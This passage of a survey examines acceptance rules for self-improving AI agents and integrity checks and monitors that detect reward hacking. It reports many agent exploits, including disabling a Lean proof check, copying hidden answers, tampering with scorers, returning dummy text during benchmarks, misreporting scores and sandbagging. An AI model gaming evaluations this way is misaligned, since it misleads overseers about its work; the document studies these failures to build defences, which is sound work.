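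*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the design to agents that edit their own instructions and working limits. Such an edit can change the data later used to judge the agent. The rule therefore takes a cautious lower estimate of the gain, which remains valid however often the loop checks it, and subtracts a penalty for the change in the data. It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Each part of the rule has a published guarantee under its own assumptions, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent produces both the edits and the data. The rule's performance on real tasks is also unknown because Sengupta left it out of the live software-engineering runs to save time.

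### Limiting the share of false accepts

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the share of false accepts instead. Their rule, TRUST, starts with an error budget *q* for a run of *T* rounds. By default it divides whatever budget remains equally among the remaining rounds. If *B* is the remaining budget and *R* the number of candidates accepted so far, the error level in round *t* is

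α = (*R* + 1) · *B* / (*T* − *t* + 1)

up to a fixed maximum. The round then uses up α/(*R* + 1) of the budget, whether or not the loop accepts the candidate. With *q* = 0.1 and ten rounds, a run might begin like this:

| Round | Accepted so far | Budget left | α | Stake needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 | Accept |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 50 | Reject |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 50 | Accept |
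| 4 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 33 | Reject |

Each acceptance lowers the threshold that the stake must reach in the next test. After four acceptances the threshold is 20, as in PACE. If the loop accepts nothing, the threshold stays at 100 for all ten rounds.

The rule can do this because a false accept adds less to the share when the loop has already accepted other candidates. With *R* earlier acceptances, a new false accept is one of at least *R* + 1, so it adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the final share. It happens with probability at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(*R* + 1), which is the amount the round takes from the budget. The rounds together take at most *q*, so the expected share is also at most *q*.

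TRUST counts an acceptance as false only if the update loses at least a set tolerance, which was 10 points in the main experiments. With *q* set to 30% in those experiments, the guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and it did not limit how many lost less.

It also depends on an assumption about reused test items. TRUST samples from a fixed pool, and the proposer learns from earlier results, so a bad candidate may look better on familiar items than it is. The main experiments allowed two points for this error. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right allowance from data.

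TRUST can also let a language model shift budget toward promising candidates. Bad advice does not break the guarantee, because the model gives its advice before the test and cannot increase the total budget. The benefit is uncertain. In the one setting that Gao and colleagues tested, the final score was 44.9% with the advice and 43.8% without it, and each figure had a standard error of more than one percentage point.

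### TRUST against greedy acceptance

The experiments used agents that edit their own instructions, memory, retrieval settings and workflow. The tasks were questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), reading comprehension (DROP) and programming (APPS). Each task was run with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, giving six settings with five runs of 30 rounds each. The loop tested one candidate per round on up to 40 items from a pool of 200, and the true effect was measured on 300 held-out items. The table shows averages over the six settings. An inferior update is one that did not improve the held-out score, and the largest loss is the biggest drop from an earlier held-out score during a run.

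| Rule | Final gain (points) | Inferior updates among acceptances | Largest loss (points) | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 23.64 | 45.59% | 4.96 | 51% |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 0.01 | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.77 | 0% | 0 | 1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 0.05 | 14% |

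TRUST clearly reduced inferior updates and losses during the runs. Greedy runs lost an average of 8.5 points from an earlier high in their worst setting, compared with 0.27 for TRUST in its worst setting. The difference in final gain is much less certain. TRUST finished ahead of greedy acceptance in four of the six settings, and its average lead was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the runs are independent. Greedy acceptance gained faster at first and fell behind only in later rounds, so a shorter run could have favoured it.

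One greedy run on APPS illustrates the kind of update that TRUST is meant to stop. The edit added an instruction for the agent to finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 sampled items, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, for an average gain of 4 points. Greedy acceptance kept the edit, and the held-out score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates across all their runs. These runs are poor evidence about run-wide error control in general, because the statistical tests had little power with 40 items. By the standard formula, the Hoeffding test requires a measured gain of 32 points to accept an update in the first round and 52 in the last.

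### Why the results seem to disagree

TRUST's results conflict less than they appear to with those of Hu and Tang, whose calibrated rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Hu and Tang did not test TRUST, and their pooled comparison could not reliably have detected a lead of 1.2 points. PACE, another calibrated rule, finished 1.2 points behind greedy acceptance in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

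The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Gao and colleagues planted faults in the starting agents. On HotpotQA, for example, the original instructions told the agent to answer with the first title it saw. Repairing such a fault brings a gain large enough to pass even a strict test. TRUST accepted only 14% of the improving candidates and still matched or slightly beat greedy acceptance, so a few large repairs must account for most of the progress. In Hu and Tang's experiments on TREC, much of the progress came in small steps that strict tests tend to reject.

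Greedy acceptance may also have looked worse in one study than in the other because the loops drew their test items differently. Hu and Tang's loops used the same items in every round, so an incumbent's lucky score could block harmful rewrites. Gao and colleagues drew a new sample from the pool each round, which weakens this effect. When Hu and Tang tried new items every round in a small exploratory test, the final gain did not rise.

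Finally, TRUST tolerates small losses, and none of Hu and Tang's rules did. Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model:

| Tolerance (points) | Final gain (points) | Inferior updates among acceptances | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 11.6 | 58% | 5.3 |

With no tolerance, TRUST accepted nothing, although PACE gained 10.2 points in the same setting. TRUST's success therefore depended as much on the tolerance as on the budget rule, and only a narrow range of tolerance values worked well.

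Inferior updates rise suddenly at a tolerance of 15 points because TRUST tests whether the candidate is worse by at least the tolerance, so a tie counts in the candidate's favour. With a tolerance of 10 points, a candidate that ties with the incumbent on all 40 items ends with a stake of about 5 to 9, depending on how many items the loop has used before. With 15 points, it ends with about 24 to 45. Under the default budget in these runs, the threshold starts at 100 and falls to 20 after four acceptances, so a candidate with no measured benefit can soon pass at the higher tolerance.

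Neither study varied the tasks, the sampling and the tests separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a loop accepts ten updates in a row and each truly lowers the agent's score by 1 point, for a total loss of 10 points. With a tolerance of 10 points per update, none of the ten counts as a false accept, so the run meets TRUST's guarantee. Gao and colleagues also derive a bound on accumulated losses, but it allows the full tolerance for every acceptance. Ten acceptances could therefore lose up to 100 points, so the bound gives no protection. Losses in their experiments were small because the evidence threshold was high and the loop accepted few updates, but the guarantee would have allowed much larger losses.

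The same problem arises in approval policies for medical software. A policy may approve an update that is not much worse than the version it replaces, a standard known as noninferiority. Over many updates, the approved software can deteriorate little by little. According to Wu and colleagues, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this deterioration in 2021 under the name bio-creep, using policies for updating medical prediction models. They considered both the number and the share of bad approvals, and one of their guarantees limits the chance of making even one bad approval, however long the policy runs. They also found that a policy becomes less able to approve good updates as it uses up its error budget. A Statistical Gödel Machine with a small test set has the same difficulty.

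The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids bio-creep by requiring evidence of a strict improvement. Sengupta's version reintroduces the risk because it accepts edits that reduce performance, as long as the loss is within a small tolerance.

A loop that must tolerate some loss can compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as with the incumbent. If no candidate may be more than 2 points worse than that version, the third one-point loss in a row breaks the limit, even though that candidate is only one point worse than the incumbent. A tight limit takes many items to check. If the difference between two versions has a variance of 0.1 per item, a 5% test needs about 1,500 items to have an 80% chance of confirming that an equally good candidate is within 2 points. With a 10-point limit, about 60 items are enough, which helps explain why large tolerances are appealing.

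The fixed version also has to be updated as the agent improves. If it stays at the starting point, the agent can gain 20 points and then lose them all without breaking the limit. One solution is to replace the fixed version with any candidate that passes a strict test of improvement over it, and to leave it unchanged when a candidate passes only because of the tolerance.

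## What an integrity check examines and what makes it independent

A statistical test takes scores as given, so a two-part rule also needs a way to tell whether a score is genuine. An integrity verdict is a judgment on one claim, namely that this version earned this score under the rules of the task. The claim is true if three conditions hold:

1. The agreed scoring procedure produced the reported number from the exact version that the loop would keep.
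2. Neither that version nor the process that made it used anything the task forbids, such as the test labels.
3. The scoring procedure worked as intended on that version, so the score measures what it is meant to measure.

The evidence may support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) audits a program that chooses investment portfolios. The audit records open cases as "unresolved", and Alzahrani warns against reading them as weak support.

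A second performance score cannot replace the integrity check's verdict. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent inferred the groups from the records. Another downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and converted them to the required format. Both received the same reward, and any further measure of accuracy would have favoured the copied answers.

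A safety limit differs from an integrity check because it restricts what a candidate may do. Alzahrani's program, for example, may not put more than 25% of its money into one asset, but a portfolio's reported return can be accurate or false whether or not the portfolio respects that limit. A limit affects the integrity verdict only when the comparison depends on it, as with Autoresearch's five-minute training limit.

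Peer reviewers also judge originality, importance and clarity, and a well-written paper can report a meaningless number. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) found an AI-written paper that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The AI system had computed a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper defined its terms, ran a controlled comparison and drew reasonable conclusions, so a reviewer who judged only the text would have found nothing wrong. When Meng and colleagues ran the submitted code with the official evaluator, it crashed.

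### Kinds of check, from mechanical to interpretive

A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. It can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches the agent's claim, so someone still has to compare the two. For example, any statement about all numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 1 is true, because there are no such numbers.

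The checker also has to be enabled. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent whose submission disabled the central check in Lean, a proof-checking language, and replaced the proof with an invalid term. The evaluator rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, as designed, but still gave the agent full marks.

When there is no formal proof, a trusted evaluator can recompute the score with a clean copy of the scoring code. This shows that the score came from the agreed procedure, but not that the agent obtained its solution fairly. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this distinction with scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks. Recomputation stopped every attempt to tamper with the scorer but no attempt to train on the test data. Blocking access to the test files stopped all training on the test data but none of the tampering, and only the two protections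 together stopped both attacks.

When two small language models worked on the same tasks without a script, they tried to alter the scorer in half the runs and never opened the test data. Recomputation prevented all of this tampering but increased running time by about 25% to 31%.

Recomputation also depends on a sound evaluator. In Saponati's experiment with a constant metric, recomputation would have exposed the scores that the agents typed in by hand, but it would have returned the same value for every version. A mismatch does not prove tampering either. In Atinafu and Cohen's control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the reported and trusted scores still differed in 11 of 240 cases when the evaluator was unprotected. They label a mismatch inconclusive unless there is other evidence of tampering or leakage.

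A rerun on unseen data can expose memorized answers and unrepresentative test sets. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels in a dataset and gave it to research agents, so the best expected accuracy for an honest method was about 80% or 70%. One agent, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in 3 of 20 runs. In such runs it had replaced the full dataset with a smaller sample or invented data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

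However, a legitimate candidate can also do worse on new data because of the winner's curse. And a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scoring procedure will score just as well on new data as on old.

Logs can show whether an agent opened the test labels or changed the scoring code, but not whether it used what it read. They also cover only the actions someone thought to record, so a log of local file access would miss an agent that downloaded its answers from the internet.

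The timing of a violation also matters. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to write a program that grades answers to mathematics problems. The submitted program looked for the expected verdict in the memory of the program that called it. It did this only when the evaluator ran it, after the agent had finished, so the record of the agent's actions contained no forbidden access.

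Comparing the written method with the code can show that the description is false, but not that the score is genuine or that the described method caused the improvement. For example, an accurate description of a program that copies the answers would pass this check.

The least mechanical check is a person or language model reading the whole record of a run. The reader can notice problems that no rule covers, but can also overlook or misread evidence. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIDAR* that this reading is necessary because violations often occur in runs that look successful, which leave no visible failure to trace back. In their system, one model reads the record in segments and proposes violations, and a second model tests each proposal against the cited passages and looks for omissions. Ordinary code confirms that the first model has covered every segment and that the cited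 passages exist.

The system found at least one violation in 299 of 300 research runs. More than half of its findings concerned misreported work or inflated contributions. Rejecting candidates for any violation would therefore reject almost all of them. The verdict has to depend mainly on violations that affect the claim the loop relies on.

### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and colleagues, a team at Google, combined several of these checks in an audit of AI-written research papers. The audit's principle has two parts, as Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, explain. Every claim needs a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain has to support the claim. There are four checks:

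- Score verification extracts the reported score from the paper and reruns the submitted code five times with the official evaluator. The paper passes if the scores agree within 1% or three standard deviations, whichever is larger.
- The specification check asks five language-model judges whether the code breaks the rules of the task or exploits the evaluator, and takes a majority vote.
- Reference verification looks up each cited work in academic databases.
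- Method-code alignment asks language-model judges whether the paper describes the algorithm that the code implements. It ignores omitted details and fails only papers that describe a fundamentally different algorithm.

The audit covered 75 papers. Five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling transactions or reducing the cost of cloud transfers. The audit did not verify scores for one problem because they depended on hardware speed.

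| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | References that do not exist | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

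Meng and colleagues built both the audit and ScientistOne, which checks its own claims in similar ways before it finishes a paper. They also had to adapt the other four systems to these problems. The table is therefore better evidence that such failures are common than that some systems are less prone to them.

The failures had very different causes. In four of its seven failures, The AI Scientist v2 submitted one version of its code but reported a score from another. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures were closer to packaging errors, since the submitted code depended on files that were missing when the auditors ran it. Only the mismatched scores resemble cheating, but both kinds of failure are grounds for rejection because the kept version does not have the reported score.

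People reviewed everything that the first three checks flagged and removed the false alarms, but nobody systematically searched the unflagged papers. At least two violations got through. One problem was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. Solutions from three systems moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but scrambled the table. The evaluator counted rows and characters but did not compare columns. A majority of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's solution, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's, so ScientistOne was recorded as having no violations despite this one.

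### Claims that must point to a recorded run

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) makes recorded evidence a condition for reporting any result. Before a run, the agent must write a contract that names the run's identifier, the measurements it will record and the files it will produce. A first gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders. After the run, a second gate queries MLflow, a tool that logs experiments, to confirm that the run exists and finished, that the files exist and, if the contract requires it, that the measurements fall within a stated range.

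Chen compared three versions of the system on eight tasks. With instructions to reflect and self-criticize but no gates, the agents claimed success on all eight but had recorded no evidence for any of them. With only the second gate, two tasks failed verification. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. Chen reports these results as hallucination rates of 100%, 25% and 0%, respectively.

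Those rates overstate the benefit of the first gate. In the version with only the second gate, that gate correctly blocked both claims that Chen counts as hallucinations. The first gate's added benefit was an early warning that let the agent repair its contract before wasting a run. The 100% figure is also hard to interpret because logging was optional in the version without gates, so a missing record does not show that the work failed. Chen ran each task once per version, with a single model.

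A recorded run can still contain a false number. Chen's example contract accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5, and the agent's own code writes the loss to the log. Requiring a recorded run would stop an agent from inventing an experiment, but not from running one with an altered scorer. Similarly, *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that a citation can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim.

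### Four senses of independence

A check can be independent in four ways, and having one does not guarantee the others.

The judge can be a different model or person from the proposer. Siow and colleagues use different models to propose and to confirm violations, because language models tend to favour their own output.

An integrity check can use evidence other than the proposer's own account. Rerunning the code provides such evidence, even if the same model ordered the rerun, because the result doesn't depend on what the model reported.

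An integrity check can be made independent by using a judge with no stake in the score, since a component that favours high scores is poorly suited to judging whether they are valid. Luo and colleagues studied the components that decide which experiments two research systems pursue and report. Each trial offered five candidates, which the researchers had ranked by training and validation results. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate when the test results followed the same ranking, but chose it in 49% of trials when the test results were reversed so that it scored best.

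Finally, a check can be made independent by denying the proposer access to it, its inputs and its records. Zheng and colleagues examined known exploits in 178 tasks and worked out which ones a separate scoring environment would have prevented. It would have protected 82% to 95% of the tasks in which agents could read hidden information, control the scorer, add undeclared files or forge the score. It would not have helped where the scorer treated a crash as a pass or accepted work that did not serve the purpose of the task.

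### A second judge or new evidence

A language model that checks an agent's transcript for cheating is a separate judge with no stake in the score, but all of its evidence comes from the agent's side of the run. If 20% of exploits leave no trace in the transcript, adding more readers can't reduce the share of missed exploits below 20%, but adding another source of evidence can.

Additional readers also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven families. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

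effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

independent judges. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. By this formula two judges are worth 1.4 votes, nine are worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges carried about 3.5 judges' worth of evidence, and that varying the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. Neither study tested integrity checks, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

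New evidence made a larger difference in Luo and colleagues' experiments. A language-model auditor that read only the finished paper classified 51% of cases correctly, which is about chance. When it also read the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly.

BenchShield, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, takes its evidence from the infrastructure that runs the agent. It records which protected files the agent could reach, what the agent changed, what passed from the agent to the scorer and where the final score came from. Fixed rules check these records for forbidden steps. Language models then examine selected parts of the records to settle questions of meaning, such as whether the agent copied an answer, but they cannot alter them.

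The integrity verdict is separate from the task score and has four possible values. "Checked" means that the run passed, "exposed" that the task made an exploit possible but nothing shows the agent used it, "violation" that the agent used or attempted one, and "inconclusive" that the evidence was missing or contradictory. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs:

| Type of run | Checked | Exposed | Violation | Inconclusive |
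|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, in a run set up as safe | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an exploit available | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Used an exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs (87.5%) and classified 121 of them correctly (96%). If the inconclusive runs count as failures, it classified 84% of all runs correctly. It wrongly flagged 3 honest runs and never marked an exploit as "checked".

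For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task description, the agent's transcript and the outcome. It was right 36% of the time. It flagged 62.5% of the honest runs but only 35% of the exploits.

The two figures are not directly comparable because the transcript test used a different, smaller sample and the model could not abstain. Many runs in the main test were also staged, either by replaying a known exploit or by running the task's own reference solution. The transcript result was worse than guessing, which suggests that the sampled transcripts were unusually misleading. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with Luo and colleagues' result.

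A second judge is still useful when the evidence is available but easy to overlook. All five judges in Google's audit could read the code that scrambled the table, but most of them missed the scrambling in two of the three cases. Flagging a paper whenever at least one judge was suspicious would have caught both, but it would also have flagged three AutoResearchClaw papers that the majority had cleared. Even here, new evidence would have been better, because a short program that compared each column before and after the rearrangement would have settled all three cases without a vote.

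### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent trains the same code with 50 random seeds and submits the best run. The score reproduces exactly, the logs show no forbidden access, and the description is accurate. But if repeated runs vary by 0.016 bits per byte, as in the experiment with the renamed variable, the best of 50 will score about 0.036 better than average by chance.

Whether choosing among seeds is valid depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the operator wants better training code, the third condition fails, because the score reflects the choice of seed. If the operator wants a single trained model and will use that exact model, choosing among seeds is legitimate, although the score still needs confirming on new data. Telling the cases apart requires a log of every seed the agent tried, or a rerun with fresh seeds.

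Published scores may hide this kind of selection. Meng and colleagues found 13 papers whose reported score differed from the rerun score on the same metric. In nine of them, the gap was within 5%, small enough to come from random variation, but the reported score was consistently the better one.

A legitimate shortcut can look like an exploit because nobody expected it. In ten of its 15 runs, The AI Scientist v2 wrote solutions that called the official evaluator to try many parameter settings at once. The audit counted this as breaking the rules. But the system was already allowed to test one setting per round with that evaluator, it was instructed to try several, and the starter code showed how to call the evaluator. Meng and colleagues attribute most of these violations to a poor fit between the system and the benchmark.

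Surprise is therefore weak evidence of a violation. The verdict should depend on the rules that applied before the run and on whether the output still serves its purpose. Scrambling the table is invalid because the values end up under the wrong headings. Some of The AI Scientist v2's transaction-scheduling solutions were also invalid because they edited a function that the task explicitly protected. Trying many settings at once is harder to judge. If the rules do not cover it, the verdict stays open until the operator decides, who should then add the decision to the rules for later candidates.

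A result can also be correct while its explanation is false. One ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide an evolutionary search. The submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model, but its score was reproducible. A loop that keeps only the code can accept this candidate. If the loop also publishes the explanation or lets the proposer build on it, the check also needs to judge the explanation separately.

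## How often integrity checks are wrong

An integrity check can pass an exploit or reject an honest result. Three numbers measure these errors. Recall is the share of exploits the check flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of honest results it flags, and precision is the share of flagged results that are exploits.

### Precision and base rates

A check's precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, depends on how common exploits are as well as on the check itself. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 results are exploits (2%), and that a check has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It rejects 19 of the 20 exploits and 49 of the 980 honest results, so only 19 of its 68 rejections (28%) are correct. It still does its main job of keeping exploits out, because only one of the 932 results it passes is an exploit.

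If *p* is the share of results that are exploits, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *p* · *r* / (*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

With 95% recall, this gives:

| Share of results that are exploits | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 13% | 43% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 4.1% | 45% | 80% |
| 11% | 70% | 92% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

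When exploits are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does. If exploits make up 2% of cases and the false alarm rate is 5%, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 28% to 29%.

An operator cannot look up the share of runs that are exploits, because it varies between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on the test that TechRadar describes and in 11% on the one that IT Brew describes. With the same check, 45% of rejections would be correct at the first rate and 70% at the second. Even BenchShield, which was right in 96% of its verdicts, wrongly flagged 3 of 84 honest runs. If 2% of runs were exploits, those error rates would make about two thirds of its rejections wrong.

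### Models that read agent records

Many integrity checks use a language model that reads the record of a run and gives it a suspicion score. The check flags every run that scores above a chosen threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. The AUROC, a common summary that does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

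*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and tested how well six language models could detect it without special training. The main test used 5,021 cases from six of the datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 2.2% and an AUROC of 0.960. At the other extreme, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of the honest cases.

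The datasets contain roughly equal numbers of exploits and honest responses. If the test cases do too, Gemini caught about 89% of the exploits. With the same error rates, if only 2% of results were exploits, about 45% of the results it flagged would be exploits.

Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain records of agents that work with tools over many steps, and these records are the closest to what a search loop produces. The four strongest models that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on these two than on the other four, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and types of exploit, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the agent format alone. The test left out records longer than 32,000 tokens, and a research run can be many times longer.

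Stronger models seem to do better on MALT, whose labels come from human reviewers at METR. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests with five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

This pilot appears to be the study behind press reports from autumn 2026, such as OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. According to OpenTools, the auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. Even a good auditor could have precision this low if exploits were rare. A check that caught 98% of exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of other runs would produce this ratio if 3.3% of runs were exploits.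 If 20% were exploits, the same check would raise about 400 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of this kind has to correct for the check's errors:

share of exploits = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example with 1,000 results, the check flags 6.8%, and the formula recovers the true share of 2%. However, the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate *f* when exploits are rare. If the operator believed that *f* was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.1%.

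Hall and Thompson illustrate the need for such auditing with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents in July 2026. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 using language models to analyse the evidence. METR warned that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. An integrity check that did the same would tend to miss exploits that the agent had explained away.

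### Finding the exploit in a research run

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can identify the commands that make up an exploit. HackBench contains 169 records of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. In one example, an agent that had to speed up a language model returned dummy text whenever the benchmark was running, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

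The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of an exploit.

Agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the records contain natural exploits. For the other 128, a language model inserted exploiting commands into a real run and then changed the later outputs to match. Two other models audited each insertion, and people settled disagreements between the two models.

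The monitor reads the whole record and lists the numbers of the commands it classifies as exploits. The benchmark scores each list by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the precision and *R* the recall of the listed commands, and averages the scores over the records. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 64.9 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.5.

These scores do not translate directly into error rates for an acceptance rule. If a run contains one exploiting command, a monitor that flags it along with one innocent command gets an F1 of 67, and a monitor that flags only an innocent command gets zero, yet both would correctly reject the run. Recall for whole runs could therefore be well above 65%. The benchmark also cannot measure false alarms on honest runs, because every record in it contains an exploit.

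Location matters when a person has to confirm the rejection. Checking one named command takes much less time than reading 264 of them.

### Errors in economics papers

Models have improved quickly at finding errors in finished research. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich had generated 1,000 economics papers with AI, too many to review by hand, so they needed automated checks. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they classified research errors in a scheme called CRED and measured how many errors of those types a model could detect.

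The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, since a model that flagged every passage would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5. They also found that the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

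The 99% here and the 65 on HackBench measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that economics papers are easier to check than agent runs. A paper is also far shorter than a typical HackBench record, and CRED covers only the types of error that its codebook defines.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

An agent's visible score can exceed its real progress because the agent cheated or made mistakes. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small task to test whether monitors can tell cheating from mistakes. An agent had to match four orders with delivery records, enter what was delivered and cite the evidence. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without valid evidence.

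To label a run, Kezendirane replayed it and then undid any manipulation in the final state by restoring removed orders or clearing unsupported completion marks. If the score fell, the manipulation had inflated it. For example, three scripted runs of six orders each had a visible score of 100%, though only three orders in each run were correct. The first agent had tried all six orders and made honest mistakes, so there was nothing to undo and its score stayed at 100%. The second had marked three untouched orders complete, and the third had removed three untouched orders from the list. Both of these scores fell to 50% when the manipulation was undone.

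The main comparison drew on 60 runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agent attempted one of the two exploits in 14 runs. Another 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. In the other two, the agent attempted only a different exploit, so the comparison excluded them. Each monitor saw the full log and a summary of what each action had changed. One version of the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score, and the other limited it to the two known exploits.

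| Monitor | Definition of manipulation | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | By effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two known exploits | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | By effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two known exploits | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
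| Two fixed rules | Two known exploits | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

The AUROC here measures how well a monitor separates exploit attempts from the 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress. Changing the instructions only made the Llama monitor trade missed exploits for false alarms. Gemini separated the two groups better and met the standard Kezendirane had set in advance, an AUROC of at least 0.70 with no more than 20% of honest failures flagged. Its AUROC was 0.80, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few exploits (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). The fixed rules did best, but they detect the same actions that the labels are based on.

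Adding the summary of changes to the evidence did not always help. When Gemini judged by effect, it caught 9 exploits and flagged one honest failure with the summary, compared with 11 exploits and three honest failures without it. When the Llama monitor was told to look for the two known exploits, it flagged 20 honest failures with the summary and 10 without it.

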